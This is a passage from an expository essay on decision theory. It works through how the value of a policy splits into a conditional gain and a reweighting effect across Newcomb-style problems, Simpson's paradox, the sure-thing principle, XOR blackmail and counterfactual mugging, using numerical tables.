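If she declines the free look, she will take one box, and with a 99 per cent accurate predictor she can expect $990,000. If she accepts, she will take both boxes whether she sees a million or nothing. She can work this out beforehand, so looking is strong evidence that the box is empty, and she can expect only $11,000. She therefore declines, and would pay any fee below $979,000 to avoid looking. Skyrms assumes only that the predictor is more than 60 per cent accurate. At 60 per cent, she would still pay up to $199,000.

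In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reverse the offer, so that the experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor foresees both whether she will pay and which boxes she will take. A follower of EDT pays. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than another of their cases, in which a prisoner pays to make a warning light less informative even though no later decision depends on it. Paying the dollar at least stops the agent from making a later choice that she already regards as a mistake. She would rather keep the dollar and commit to taking one box whatever she saw, but that option is not available.

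A follower of CDT takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so she values looking and not looking equally and will not pay to avoid looking. But the predictor has foreseen her choice too, so agents like her still leave with an average of $11,000.

Schwarz uses the same offer against line 3 of Good's proof, which relies on the agent's present probabilities. If the agent is sure that she will decline to look and will take one box, she is 99 per cent confident that the million is there. Line 3 then gives looking an expected value of 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $991,000. This is far too high, because if she did look she would almost certainly find nothing. The figure adds the conditional gain of $1,000 to the $990,000 she expects now, but leaves out the reweighting effect.

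### Diffractor's version of the argument

Diffractor's Alignment Forum post *VOI is Only Nonnegative When Information is Uncorrelated With Future Action* (VOI stands for value of information) presents the whole problem as a breakdown of the proof that free information cannot hurt. It relaxes the proof's assumptions in two steps.

The first step replaces P(s | o) with P(s | o, a), so that the state of the world can depend on the agent's action. Choosing the best action for each observation still cannot lower expected utility as long as the observation probabilities stay fixed. For example, a student's decision whether to study affects her chance of passing but not which topics the exam covers, so learning the topics in advance cannot lower her expected utility.

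The second step lets the observation probabilities depend on what the agent does later. This breaks the proof at line 5. Diffractor gives Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent Newcomb problem, and stories with stable time loops as examples.

The dependence is now circular, because the agent's action depends on what she observes, and what she observes depends on how she is likely to act. Diffractor handles this with a *fixed point*. Given a set of observation probabilities, the agent's policy determines how likely each action is, and these action probabilities determine a new set of observation probabilities. At a fixed point, the new set equals the original. If the observation probabilities vary continuously with the action probabilities, a standard theorem guarantees that every policy has at least one fixed point.

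Suppose a predictor puts the million in place with probability 0.01 + 0.98q, where q is the overall probability that the agent takes one box. If the agent always takes one box, q is 1 and the probability of the million is 0.99. If she always takes both, it is 0.01. An agent with the contrary policy does the opposite of what the placement of the million would suggest, taking one box only when the million is missing. If F is the probability that the million is there, then q = 1 − F, and the only solution of F = 0.01 + 0.98(1 − F) is F = 0.5. Even this policy therefore has a definite expected value, $500,500.

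However, a fixed point need not be unique. If the predictor matches the agent's probability exactly, then F = q. If the agent also takes one box when the million is there and both when it is not, then q = F, and every value of F from 0 to 1 is consistent. The setup does not determine F, so the policy could be worth anything from $1,000 to $1,000,000. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their predictor responds to what the agent would do at one specific observation, and the policy specifies that action directly.

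### When no reversal is possible

Diffractor's title is a little too strong. Information correlated with future action can be harmless, because the reweighting effect can be zero or positive.

It is zero if the observation probabilities are the same under both policies, as they are for the walker, whose plans for the umbrella do not influence the forecaster. It is also zero if every observation has the same value under the new policy, because moving probability between equally good observations does not change expected utility. In either case, a policy that does better after every observation does better overall.

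The reweighting effect is positive if the new policy shifts probability towards observations that are better under that policy. For example, a driver who finds payment insulting might rescue 90 per cent of the people who would refuse to pay but only 10 per cent of those who would offer. Paying is then worth 0.1 × 990 = 99 and not paying 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. A traveller who switches from paying to not paying has a conditional gain of 1 and a reweighting effect of +800. The driver's forecast matters as much as it did before, but now refusing to pay improves the chance of rescue as well as the outcome in town.

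When there are more than two observations, a new policy may make some good ones more likely and others less likely. A policy that is better after every observation cannot be worse overall if, for every level of utility, it makes the agent at least as likely to get an observation whose value under the new policy is at or above that level. The second way of making the split gives a parallel test that uses the values under the old policy, and passing either test is enough. A reversal therefore requires a shift in probabilities that fails both tests. The traveller's shift fails both because being in town is far better than being in the desert whether or not she pays.

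A harmful shift in which observations occur may be too small to outweigh the conditional gain. Let d be the amount of probability that moves from some observations to others, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest conditional values under the new policy. The reweighting effect can lower expected utility by at most d × R, so the new policy is better overall if the conditional gain is larger than d × R. In the desert, d is 0.8 and R is 1,000, and the loss of 800 is the largest this bound allows. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a predictor with accuracy r gives d = 2r − 1 and R = $1,000,000. If r is between 50 and 50.05 per cent, always taking both boxes is better than always taking one, because the conditional gain of $1,000 outweighs the reweighting effect.

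### What observation-by-observation choice leaves out

These losses occur even though every term in the conditional gain, including the conditional probabilities, is correct. The traveller in town is right that the desert is behind her and that keeping the money makes her better off by 10. The agent who sees the million is right that it will still be there if she takes both boxes.

Comparing whole policies after she has looked would not help the agent either. Given that she has seen the million, the policy of always taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and the policy of always taking one is worth $1,000,000, the same as the acts themselves. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that, to act as she would have committed herself to act, she must both evaluate her decision rule instead of her single act and do so without conditioning on what she has seen.

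Choosing the best action for each observation maximizes each V(π | o) but ignores P(o | π). This is harmless when the observation probabilities are the same for every policy. Otherwise, the rule leaves out the second sum, which is −800 for the traveller and −$980,000 for the agent with two transparent boxes. The arithmetic does not settle whether someone who has already reached town has any reason to care about that sum.

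## The sure-thing principle and what it means to shift a probability

The idea that an act must be better overall if it is better in every case predates Newcomb's problem. Savage illustrated it in *The Foundations of Statistics* with a businessman considering buying a piece of property before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democratic candidate was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was going to win. Savage concludes that he should buy, even though he does not know who will win.

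This is the *sure-thing principle*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), states it for any two acts f and g and any event B. If a person would prefer f to g on learning that B is true, and also on learning that B is false, she should prefer f to g when she knows nothing about B. Savage knew of no other principle outside logic that people accept so readily. His formal theory uses a postulate that compares acts without mentioning knowledge instead of this version, because words like "knowing" would have needed further axioms.

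### The businessman and the mayor

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a case in which the principle gives bad advice. In a passage that Pearl quotes from *The Sure Thing Principle* (1983), Jeffrey makes the election mayoral and supposes that buying the property would improve one candidate's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman expects this candidate to be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys.

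Suppose that the businessman gains 1 by buying, whoever wins, that he loses 10 if the bad mayor wins, and that buying raises the bad mayor's chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent.

| | Value if the bad mayor wins | Value if the rival wins | Probability that the bad mayor wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −9 | 1 | 0.6 | −5 |
| Do not buy | −10 | 0 | 0.4 | −4 |

Buying is better by 1 in each column but worse by 1 overall, because the reweighting effect of −2 outweighs the conditional gain of 1. Buying would be better only if it raised the bad mayor's chance by less than 10 percentage points.

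The businessman does best to wait and buy after the election, provided nobody foresees the purchase. The bad mayor's chance then stays at 40 per cent, and the businessman can expect 1 − 4 = −3. But suppose the voters know that he will buy whoever wins, and this sways them as much as a purchase before the election would have. The bad mayor's chance is then 60 per cent again, so planning to buy after the election is worth −5, while planning not to buy is worth −4. The businessman is now in the same position as the stranded traveller. Once he knows the result, he gains by buying whoever has won, but he would have done better with a policy of not buying.

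One way to defend the principle is to divide the possibilities differently. Suppose buying can only help the bad mayor. Then there is a 40 per cent chance that she would win whatever the businessman did, a 20 per cent chance that she would win only if he bought, and a 40 per cent chance that she would lose either way. In the second case, buying is worth −9 and not buying is worth 0, so buying is not better in every case and the principle no longer recommends it.

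This works because the businessman's purchase cannot affect which of these three cases he is in. But an agent cannot choose how an observation divides up the possibilities. The traveller observes that he is in town, but not whether the driver would have left him behind if he had been unwilling to pay.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians know a reversal with the same arithmetic. In *Simpson's paradox*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines it, an association between two variables emerges, disappears or reverses when the population is split into groups. An older version of the entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, gives the example of a university that is hiring in two departments:

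| | Men who got a job | Women who got a job |
|---|---|---|
| History | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Geography | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Both departments | 7 of 13 (54%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |

Women were hired at a higher rate than men in each department but at a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to History, where jobs were harder to get. The overall difference can be split into the same two parts as the difference between policies. Going from men to women, the conditional gain is 5 percentage points, and the reweighting effect is a loss of about 12.7 points.

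The applicants in this table did not choose their sex, but in 1972 the mathematician Colin Blyth showed how to turn any table of this kind into a choice. Pearl describes Blyth's game, which works as follows with the hiring figures. A box holds the 26 application files. A bettor chooses whether to draw files at random until she gets a man's or until she gets a woman's, and receives $1 if that applicant got a job. If she knew that the file would come from History, she would prefer a woman's, which would be worth 25 cents on average, against 20 for a man's. If she knew that it would come from Geography, she would again prefer a woman's, at 80 cents against 75. Yet if she doesn't know the department, a man's file is worth 54 cents and a woman's 46. Choosing a woman's file instead of a man's raises the probability of History from 5/13 to 8/13.

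Blyth recalled in 2015 that the game had at first worried Savage, who later denied that it was a counterexample to his principle. Pearl thinks it is one. Malinas's *Simpson's Paradox* (2001) calls the alleged counterexamples spurious. The dispute is partly about wording, since Pearl agrees that the game does not refute a version of the principle that includes a condition Savage took for granted.

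A third kind of reversal is the *Will Rogers effect*, named after the comedian who supposedly joked that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Suppose one group has scores of 4, 8 and 9, averaging 7, and another has scores of 1, 2 and 3, averaging 2. If the person who scored 4 moves to the second group, the averages rise to 8.5 and 2.5, but the average of all six people is still 4.5. The conditional gain of 1 and the reweighting effect of −1 cancel out.

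Doctors see this when better tests move mildly ill people from the "healthy" group to the "ill" group. Average survival then rises in both groups, although nobody lives any longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from American schools. Between 1992 and 2002, average scores on the verbal part of the SAT, a college admission test, fell among students at every grade level from A+ to C. Yet the overall average rose from 501 to 516. Grades had become more generous, so each level lost its best students to the level above.

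In the Will Rogers effect, each group improves only because its membership changes, and no individual is better off. The traveller's conditional gain, by contrast, is real, because anyone who keeps the money in town has 10 more than he would have had if he had paid.

### Two conditions on the principle

Pearl repairs the principle by adding a condition. In his *causal sure-thing principle*, the inference from "better given B and better given not-B" to "better overall" holds as long as

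P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g))

The expression do(f) means that someone intervenes to bring f about. P(B | do(f)) is the probability that B would then have, which can differ from the proportion of B among people who happen to do f. If both acts give B the same probability b, then

V(f) − V(g) = b × [V(f | B) − V(g | B)] + (1 − b) × [V(f | not-B) − V(g | not-B)]

If f is at least as good as g in both cases, neither bracket can be negative, so f is at least as good overall. If the acts gave B different probabilities, we could not factor out a common b. The proof of Good's theorem also assumes that the choice does not affect the probability when it multiplies both sides by P(o).

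Pearl also states the principle for populations. An action that makes an event more likely in every group makes it more likely in the whole population, as long as the action does not change the groups' relative sizes. Individuals may still move between groups. If equal numbers of people moved each way between Oklahoma and California, the two states' averages could not both rise while their combined average stayed the same. All of the reversals above involve a change in relative sizes or probabilities, such as the bad mayor's chance rising from 0.4 to 0.6.

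Jeffrey had proposed a stricter condition, limiting the principle to cases in which the acts have no tendency to help or hinder any of the possible states, as reflected in probabilistic independence between states and acts. Pearl calls this condition "overkill" because states and acts can be statistically related even when the acts don't affect the states.

The figures in Simpson's 1951 paper show the difference. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients recovered, against 4 of 7 untreated ones. Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients recovered, against 2 of 5 untreated ones. Treated patients had the higher recovery rate in both sexes, but the overall rate was 50 per cent with or without treatment. Treatment was more common among women, so sex and treatment were not independent, and Jeffrey's condition rules out applying the principle. Pearl's condition allows it, because treatment does not change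 a patient's sex. If the figures reflect the true probabilities, a patient should take the treatment.

Separate figures for each group can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses birth control pills, which promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. The pill could raise the risk of clots both among pregnant women and among women who are not pregnant, yet lower it overall. The overall figures are the right guide to the pill's effect because the pill changes who becomes pregnant. The same table could describe either case, so one has to know whether the act affects the grouping to decide which figures to use.

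Pearl's and Jeffrey's conditions give different results in Newcomb's problem. Let B be the event that the opaque box contains the million. Taking one box does not cause B, so Pearl's condition holds, and the principle implies that the agent should take both boxes. But B is much more probable given that the agent takes one box, so Jeffrey's condition fails and the principle does not apply. Choosing between the two conditions is in effect choosing between CDT and EDT, and the same choice comes up when a whole policy might affect a probability.

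### Causing, indicating and being predictable

P(o | π) is the probability of observation o *if* the agent has policy π. There are three main ways to understand this "if".

With *causal dependence*, having the policy helps cause the observation. For example, the trainer learns a bettor's policy and prepares the horse accordingly. Similarly, Parfit's motorist is unwilling to pay, and this causes the blush that the other driver sees.

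With *evidential dependence*, having the policy is evidence about which observation will occur, whether or not the policy affects the observation. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) give the example of a parasite that makes people ill and also fond of cats, in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Someone who pets a kitten has evidence that he is infected, but the petting did not infect him. Under EDT he should not pet the kitten, but under CDT he should.

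With *predictive dependence*, a predictor works out what the agent's way of deciding would lead her to do, and what she observes depends on that prediction. The prediction and the act agree because they come from the same calculation, as two pocket calculators agree about the same sum. *Functional Decision Theory* is built on this idea. When an agent who follows the theory sees that the transparent box is full, she supposes that her decision procedure, given a full box as input, outputs "one box", rather than treating the million as settled. On that supposition the predictor has probably filled the box, so she takes one box.

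Predictive dependence is not ordinary causation, since the prediction comes before the act. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) roughly describe the agent as choosing the logical fact of what she will choose, which affects both her act and the contents of the box. They note that people who defend such theories often want to take one box in Newcomb's problem without following EDT in medical cases like the parasite case. The parasite does not calculate what anyone will do, so the dependence there is evidential but not predictive.

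### The moment of evaluation

Whether a policy can cause an observation depends on when the agent evaluates the policy. Cooper and colleagues imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's genes. After the agent is born, committing to take one box can't influence the prediction, so a follower of CDT who chooses a policy even in advance will find it best to take both boxes. To get a different answer, she would have to evaluate the policies from a time before she was born and imagine intervening on her own genes.

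The same change can be made to the desert case. Suppose that a gene settles whether a traveller would pay, and that the driver uses a genetic test that is right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds of people. Half of all travellers have the gene for paying. With the earlier utilities, the two policies compare as follows:

| When the policies are evaluated | Causal value of paying and refusing | Evidential value of paying and refusing |
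|---|---|---|
| Before the traveller's birth | 891 and 100 | 891 and 100 |
| After birth, before the desert | 495 and 500 | 891 and 100 |
| In town | 990 and 1,000 | 990 and 1,000 |

In the middle row, the traveller's genes are fixed, so he has a 50 per cent chance of passing the test whatever he now resolves to do. Paying therefore has a causal value of 0.5 × 990 = 495, and refusing has a causal value of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. The reweighting effect of switching to refusal is zero on the causal reading and −800 on the evidential reading. If the driver instead judged him by his face, and his face showed what he had resolved, the causal values in that row would be 891 for paying and 100 for refusing.

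"The best policy in advance" is therefore incomplete until one says in advance of what, and in which sense of "if". Cooper and colleagues use the evidential sense. They note that it agrees with the causal sense if one evaluates the policies from a point early enough for all of the dependence to be causal. (Their main question is whether an agent who thinks she might be a simulation inside the predictor could reach the same policy through CDT.)

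In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent in Newcomb's problem can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost her another $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Under the contract, also taking the second box would lose her $1,000 overall, so even a follower of CDT will take only one. Whether she signs depends on when the prediction is made. If she can sign beforehand, she does, because a perfect predictor will then fill the box and she will end up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. If the prediction has already been made, she refuses, because signing would cost $300,000 and could not change what is in the box. A follower of EDT never signs, because he expects to take one box anyway.

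### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend EDT to agents who act several times and learn something after each action. An *action-evidential* agent predicts her next observation from her next action, while a *policy-evidential* agent also uses everything she would do later.

In the example, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and he may later come across a kitten. The policy-evidential agent considers at the start that he would not pet a kitten if he met one. He takes this as evidence that he is not infected, so he does not go to the doctor. The action-evidential agent will count his restraint as evidence only when a kitten is in front of him, so he goes to the doctor.

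The difference matters a good deal in the earlier desert example, where 1,000 of the 2,000 travellers would pay and 1,000 would not. Suppose one traveller does not know which kind he is, and his next action is to wait by the road. Half of the travellers reach town, so if he is an action-evidential agent, he puts his chance of reaching town at 0.5, whichever policy he is considering.

A policy-evidential agent, as Everitt and colleagues define it, conditions on its actual behaviour fitting the policy. A traveller who is left in the desert never has to decide whether to pay, so his behaviour fits both policies. Conditioning on paying therefore removes only the 100 refusers who reach town, which leaves 1,900 travellers, 900 of them in town. Conditioning on refusing removes only the 900 payers who reach town, which leaves 1,100 travellers, 100 of them in town.

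| What the traveller conditions on | Chance of town if he pays | Chance of town if he refuses | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His next action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 495 | 500 |
| Behaviour that fits the policy | 0.474 | 0.091 | 469 | 91 |
| Being the kind of person who has the policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 891 | 100 |

Only the last row matches P(o | π) as defined at the start, because a policy includes what the agent would do after observations that never occur.

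Even so, the policy-evidential agent does not pay. Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be the best one after every sequence of events, and once the agent is in town, it does better to keep the money. They say this requirement also rules out most plans to make rain less likely by doing something very improbable whenever it rains, because the improbable action would usually not be the best one once it was raining.

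CDT has only one natural extension in their framework. They prove that intervening on all of an agent's later actions gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone. A later action can't cause an earlier observation, and intervening on it gives no evidence about the past. Their causal agent therefore also puts the chance of reaching town at 0.5 under both policies.

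### What the predictor is asked

In the transparent Newcomb problem, a policy's value can depend on exactly what the predictor forecasts. An example is the *matching policy* of taking one box if the large box is full and both boxes if it is empty.

The earlier calculations used a *full-box rule*, under which the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, the matching policy has an expected value of $990,010 under this rule.

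Under an *actual-choice rule*, the predictor asks what the agent will in fact do. Suppose that the predictor is perfect. If she predicts one box, she fills the large box, and the agent sees the million and takes one box. If she predicts both, she leaves it empty, and the agent takes both. Either prediction would be correct, so nothing in the description settles whether the agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000. The four policies fare as follows with a perfect predictor:

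| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Full-box rule | Actual-choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both | One box | $0 | No consistent outcome |
| Both | Both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The third row is the contrary policy, which makes every actual-choice prediction false. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the difficulty is not really about causation. The claim that the large box is full in 99 per cent of the cases in which the agent takes one box says nothing about why, but the contrary policy would make it false too, because the agent takes one box only when the large box is empty.

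A predictor could also use an *empty-box rule*, filling the large box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it empty. At 99 per cent accuracy, the matching policy is then worth only $10,990. The best policy is to take both boxes on seeing the million and leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box empty, which is worth 0.99 × 1,001,000 = $990,990. Someone who knew only that the predictor was 99 per cent accurate could not tell which of these opposite policies to adopt.

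### Fixed points and their limits

Diffractor's fixed points can supply the missing probabilities when the observation and the action depend on each other. Let F again be the probability that the box is full, q the overall probability that the agent takes one box, and f(q) the probability that the predictor fills the box in response to q. F is a fixed point if f(q) = F.

With two observations, it is easy to see why a fixed point must exist. As F goes from 0 to 1, f(q) varies continuously and stays between 0 and 1. Its curve therefore starts at or above the line f(q) = F and ends at or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere.

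*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning agents on Newcomb's problem and uses a map f of this kind. A predictor with accuracy α predicts that the agent will take one box with probability (2α − 1)q + (1 − α). This probability is 0.98q + 0.01 at 99 per cent accuracy, and 0.5 at 50 per cent accuracy whatever the agent does. The large box is opaque and the agent learns nothing before choosing, so q fully describes the agent's policy.

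When the agent can see into the box, a fixed point does not guarantee accurate predictions. Suppose f(q) = q, so the predictor forecasts one box exactly as often as the agent takes one. With the contrary policy, q = 1 − F, and the fixed point is F = 0.5. The predictor forecasts one box half the time and the agent takes one box half the time, but every forecast is wrong.

Several fixed points are possible even if the predictor does not match the agent's probability exactly. Suppose the predictor takes three independent samples of the agent's overall behaviour and predicts the majority choice. The probability that at least two of the three are one-box choices is f(q) = 3q² − 2q³. With the matching policy, q equals F, and the equation F = 3F² − 2F³ has solutions 0, 0.5 and 1, at which the policy is worth $1,000, $500,500 and $1,000,000 respectively.

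The construction is also limited because no map f from overall action frequencies can express the full-box rule. At 99 per cent accuracy, that rule gives the matching policy a full box with probability 0.99. The agent then takes one box 99 per cent of the time, so f(0.99) would have to be 0.99. The same rule gives the contrary policy a full box with probability 0.01. That agent takes one box whenever she sees an empty box, which is also 99 per cent of the time, so f(0.99) would have to be 0.01. The predictor treats the two agents differently because they take one box after different observations.

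Using the map 0.98q + 0.01 anyway would give the matching policy only one fixed point, F = 0.5, and therefore a value of $500,500 instead of the correct $990,010.

The remedy is to let the observation probabilities depend on the whole policy. Cooper and colleagues mainly study problems with a single observation, but they also describe an extension in which the dependence function takes a separate set of action probabilities for each observation. If π(one box | full) is the probability that the agent takes one box on seeing a full one, the full-box rule becomes

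P(full | π) = 0.01 + 0.98 × π(one box | full)

The right-hand side does not contain F, so there is no loop to solve, and every policy has exactly one expected utility.

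## Two meanings of "best for each observation", and cases that differ

A traveller who decides not to pay the driver takes the better action in town. His new policy is also at least as good as his old one wherever he ends up. These two facts are easy to confuse because both are true in this problem and in the transparent Newcomb problem. In other problems, an agent can take the best action after every observation and still have a policy that does worse given some of those observations.

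Let π be the agent's old policy and π′ her new one.

- **Claim A (best actions):** after each observation, the action under π′ has the highest expected utility given that observation and that action.
- **Claim B (better everywhere):** V(π′ | o) ≥ V(π | o) for every observation o.

Claim A compares actions after a single observation, while Claim B compares whole policies, including after observations where both prescribe the same action.

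### What each claim guarantees

If claim B holds, no term in the conditional gain is negative, so any overall loss must come from the reweighting effect.

Claim A gives no such guarantee, because it allows V(π′ | o) to be lower than V(π | o). For any observation o, let m be the policy that takes the old action after o and follows π′ after every other observation. Then

V(π′ | o) − V(π | o) = [V(π′ | o) − V(m | o)] + [V(m | o) − V(π | o)]

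The first bracket is the *direct gain*. Under claim A it can't be negative, because π′ and m differ only in the action after o. The second bracket is the *cross effect*, where the action after o stays the same and only the agent's plans for other observations change. Claim A doesn't limit how negative this effect can be, so a loss under claim A can come from cross effects, reweighting or both.

If every cross effect is zero, as in the umbrella example, claim A implies claim B.

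A game in *Updateless Decision Theory*, a page on LessWrong, shows how much the claims can differ. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and lets her choose $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two choices differ. If she expects that she would take $10 after tails, her best action after heads is to take $10, because asking for $20 would get her nothing. The same holds with heads and tails swapped. Always taking $10 therefore satisfies claim A, although always taking $20 would give her $10 more after either result. If she switches from $20 to $10 after both results, the direct gain after each is 10 (she gets $10 instead of nothing), but the cross effect is −20.

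### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised a blackmail problem in which a follower of EDT pays for good news. *Functional Decision Theory* retells it with a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

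- The house has termites.
- The homeowner would pay on receiving the letter.

The predictor explains this rule in the letter. Paying does nothing to the termites. The name comes from "exclusive or", the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

Suppose that the probability of termites is 1 per cent and the predictor is never wrong. The following table shows what happens under each policy:

| Policy | Termites (probability 0.01) | No termites (probability 0.99) |
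|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Always paying costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and always refusing costs $10,000. Expected termite damage is the same either way, but the payer also pays $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100.

The homeowner doesn't observe the termites, though. She observes whether a letter comes:

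| Policy | Probability of a letter | Value given a letter | Value given no letter | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |

A follower of EDT who receives the letter reasons that exactly one of its statements is true. If she pays, the true statement must be that she would pay, so the house has no termites and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, the true statement must be the one about termites, and she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, which satisfies claim A. *Functional Decision Theory* notes that she would pay even with perfect self-knowledge, because the link between paying and a sound house comes from the rule for sending letters, not from a hidden motive.

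Claim B fails when no letter arrives. The homeowner then has nothing to decide, but switching her policy from refusing to paying lowers the value of her situation from $0 to −$1,000,000, because a refuser who gets no letter has no termites, while a payer who gets no letter has them.

Of 1,000 homeowners, 10 have termites. If all 1,000 would refuse to pay after getting a letter, the 10 with termites get letters. If all would pay, the other 990 get letters. The people who get letters do far better in the second case, but only because they are different people. The same thing happens in the Will Rogers effect.

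*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls the correlation between paying and having no termites spurious, since willingness to pay does not change how often people have termites. The two are independent before any letter arrives and become correlated only among people who receive a letter, because the predictor uses both to decide who gets one.

Which part of the earlier split is responsible for the $990 loss depends on how one makes the split. If the conditional gain uses the old probabilities, switching from refusing to paying gives a conditional gain of −$980,010 and a reweighting effect of +$979,020. If it uses the new probabilities, the figures are +$979,010 and −$980,000. When claim B fails, the two versions can differ even in the sign of each part.

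A follower of CDT refuses. Let p be her probability of termites after she has read the letter. Her decision cannot change p, so her expected cost is $1,000,000p + $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000p if she refuses. Read causally, claim A therefore favours refusing, which is also the best policy in advance. If a follower of EDT compared whole policies before any letter could arrive, she would also choose to refuse, and she would pay up to $990 for a way to bind herself to that choice.

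The case does not depend on a perfect predictor either. If the predictor correctly identifies 90 per cent of payers and 90 per cent of refusers, a refuser who gets a letter has an 8.3 per cent chance of termites, against 0.1 per cent for a payer. A follower of EDT still pays, which costs her an extra $892 on average. The loss can be much larger. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the target is an artificial agent that trades shares, the demand is $100 million, and the bad news is a scandal that has a 0.4 per cent chance of being real and would cost $150 million. A policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million.

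Isaacs and Levinstein see the problem as further evidence that EDT encourages people to avoid unwelcome information. They prefer their own case of the prisoner and the warning light, partly because it needs no exotic predictor.

### Counterfactual mugging

In XOR blackmail, changing the policy changes both how likely a letter is and what its absence means. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, changing the policy does not change the observation probabilities. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether she would have paid after heads, and gives her $10,000 only if she would have. The game will never be repeated. (Nesov has heads and tails the other way round.)

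| Policy | Value after heads | Value after tails | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on request | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, paying causes nothing good. It isn't evidence of anything good either, since the $10,000 was available only if the coin landed tails. Followers of EDT and followers of CDT both refuse, so refusing satisfies claim A.

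Claim B fails after tails, where refusing costs the agent $10,000. If she switches from paying to refusing, the three parts of the change are:

- a direct gain of 0.5 × 100 = $50
- a cross effect of 0.5 × (−10,000) = −$5,000
- a reweighting effect of $0.

The stranded traveller loses because his policy makes a good observation rare. The agent in counterfactual mugging sees heads half the time whatever her policy is. She loses because her plan for heads changes what she is paid after tails.

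Good's proof also fails in a different way here. When the bettor's trainer knows her policy, the proof fails at line 5, because the two sides no longer have the same probabilities. Here, each observation has a probability of 0.5 on both sides, and the proof fails at line 4, the claim that the best action after an observation is worth at least as much as any action chosen beforehand. An agent who has committed to paying after heads gets $10,000 after tails. An agent who waits, and who would have refused to pay after heads, gets nothing after tails, whatever she does then.

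One of Nesov's readers proposed a more ordinary version. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Another reader asked whether Bob would have handed over the prize only if you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Without that condition, your willingness to repay him doesn't affect what you would have won, so there is no cross effect.

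Cross effects can also come from different encounters. Another reader imagined a predictor called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise meets Omega. Before either encounter, being willing to pay Omega has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p), and being unwilling has an expected value of $10,000p. Willingness is better only if p is below about 33 per cent.

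The verdicts also depend on what counts as "in advance". *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega makes its prediction from a detailed scan of the agent. Before the scan, followers of both EDT and CDT would commit to paying. After the scan but before the agent sees the coin, a follower of CDT would refuse to commit, because she can no longer affect what Omega knows about her and committing would only lose her an expected $50. A follower of EDT would still commit, provided she regards her decision as evidence of what the scan shows. After seeing heads, both refuse. These verdicts assume the agent is sure she is not a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction. If she thinks she might be, both theories can favour paying.

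*Two Types of Updatelessness* classifies problems by who benefits when an agent commits in advance to the best policy. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because the benefit goes to a version of the agent who saw tails, and the agent who saw heads knows that this version does not exist. For her, the commitment was a gamble that turned out badly. In an "all-upside" case, the commitment improves the result however things turn out. An example is committing to pay a driver who never makes mistakes, since the agent is then rescued for a small payment instead of facing certain death.

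### Observations that cannot occur

A driver who never makes mistakes creates a problem for claim B. With the earlier utilities, in which survival is worth 1,000 and paying costs 10, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Probability of reaching town | Value in town | Value in the desert | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 990 | Undefined | 990 |
| Do not pay | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

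Values are undefined for observations that never occur under the policy, so no observation has a value under both policies. We therefore cannot say that refusing is better in town, although it is plainly worse overall.

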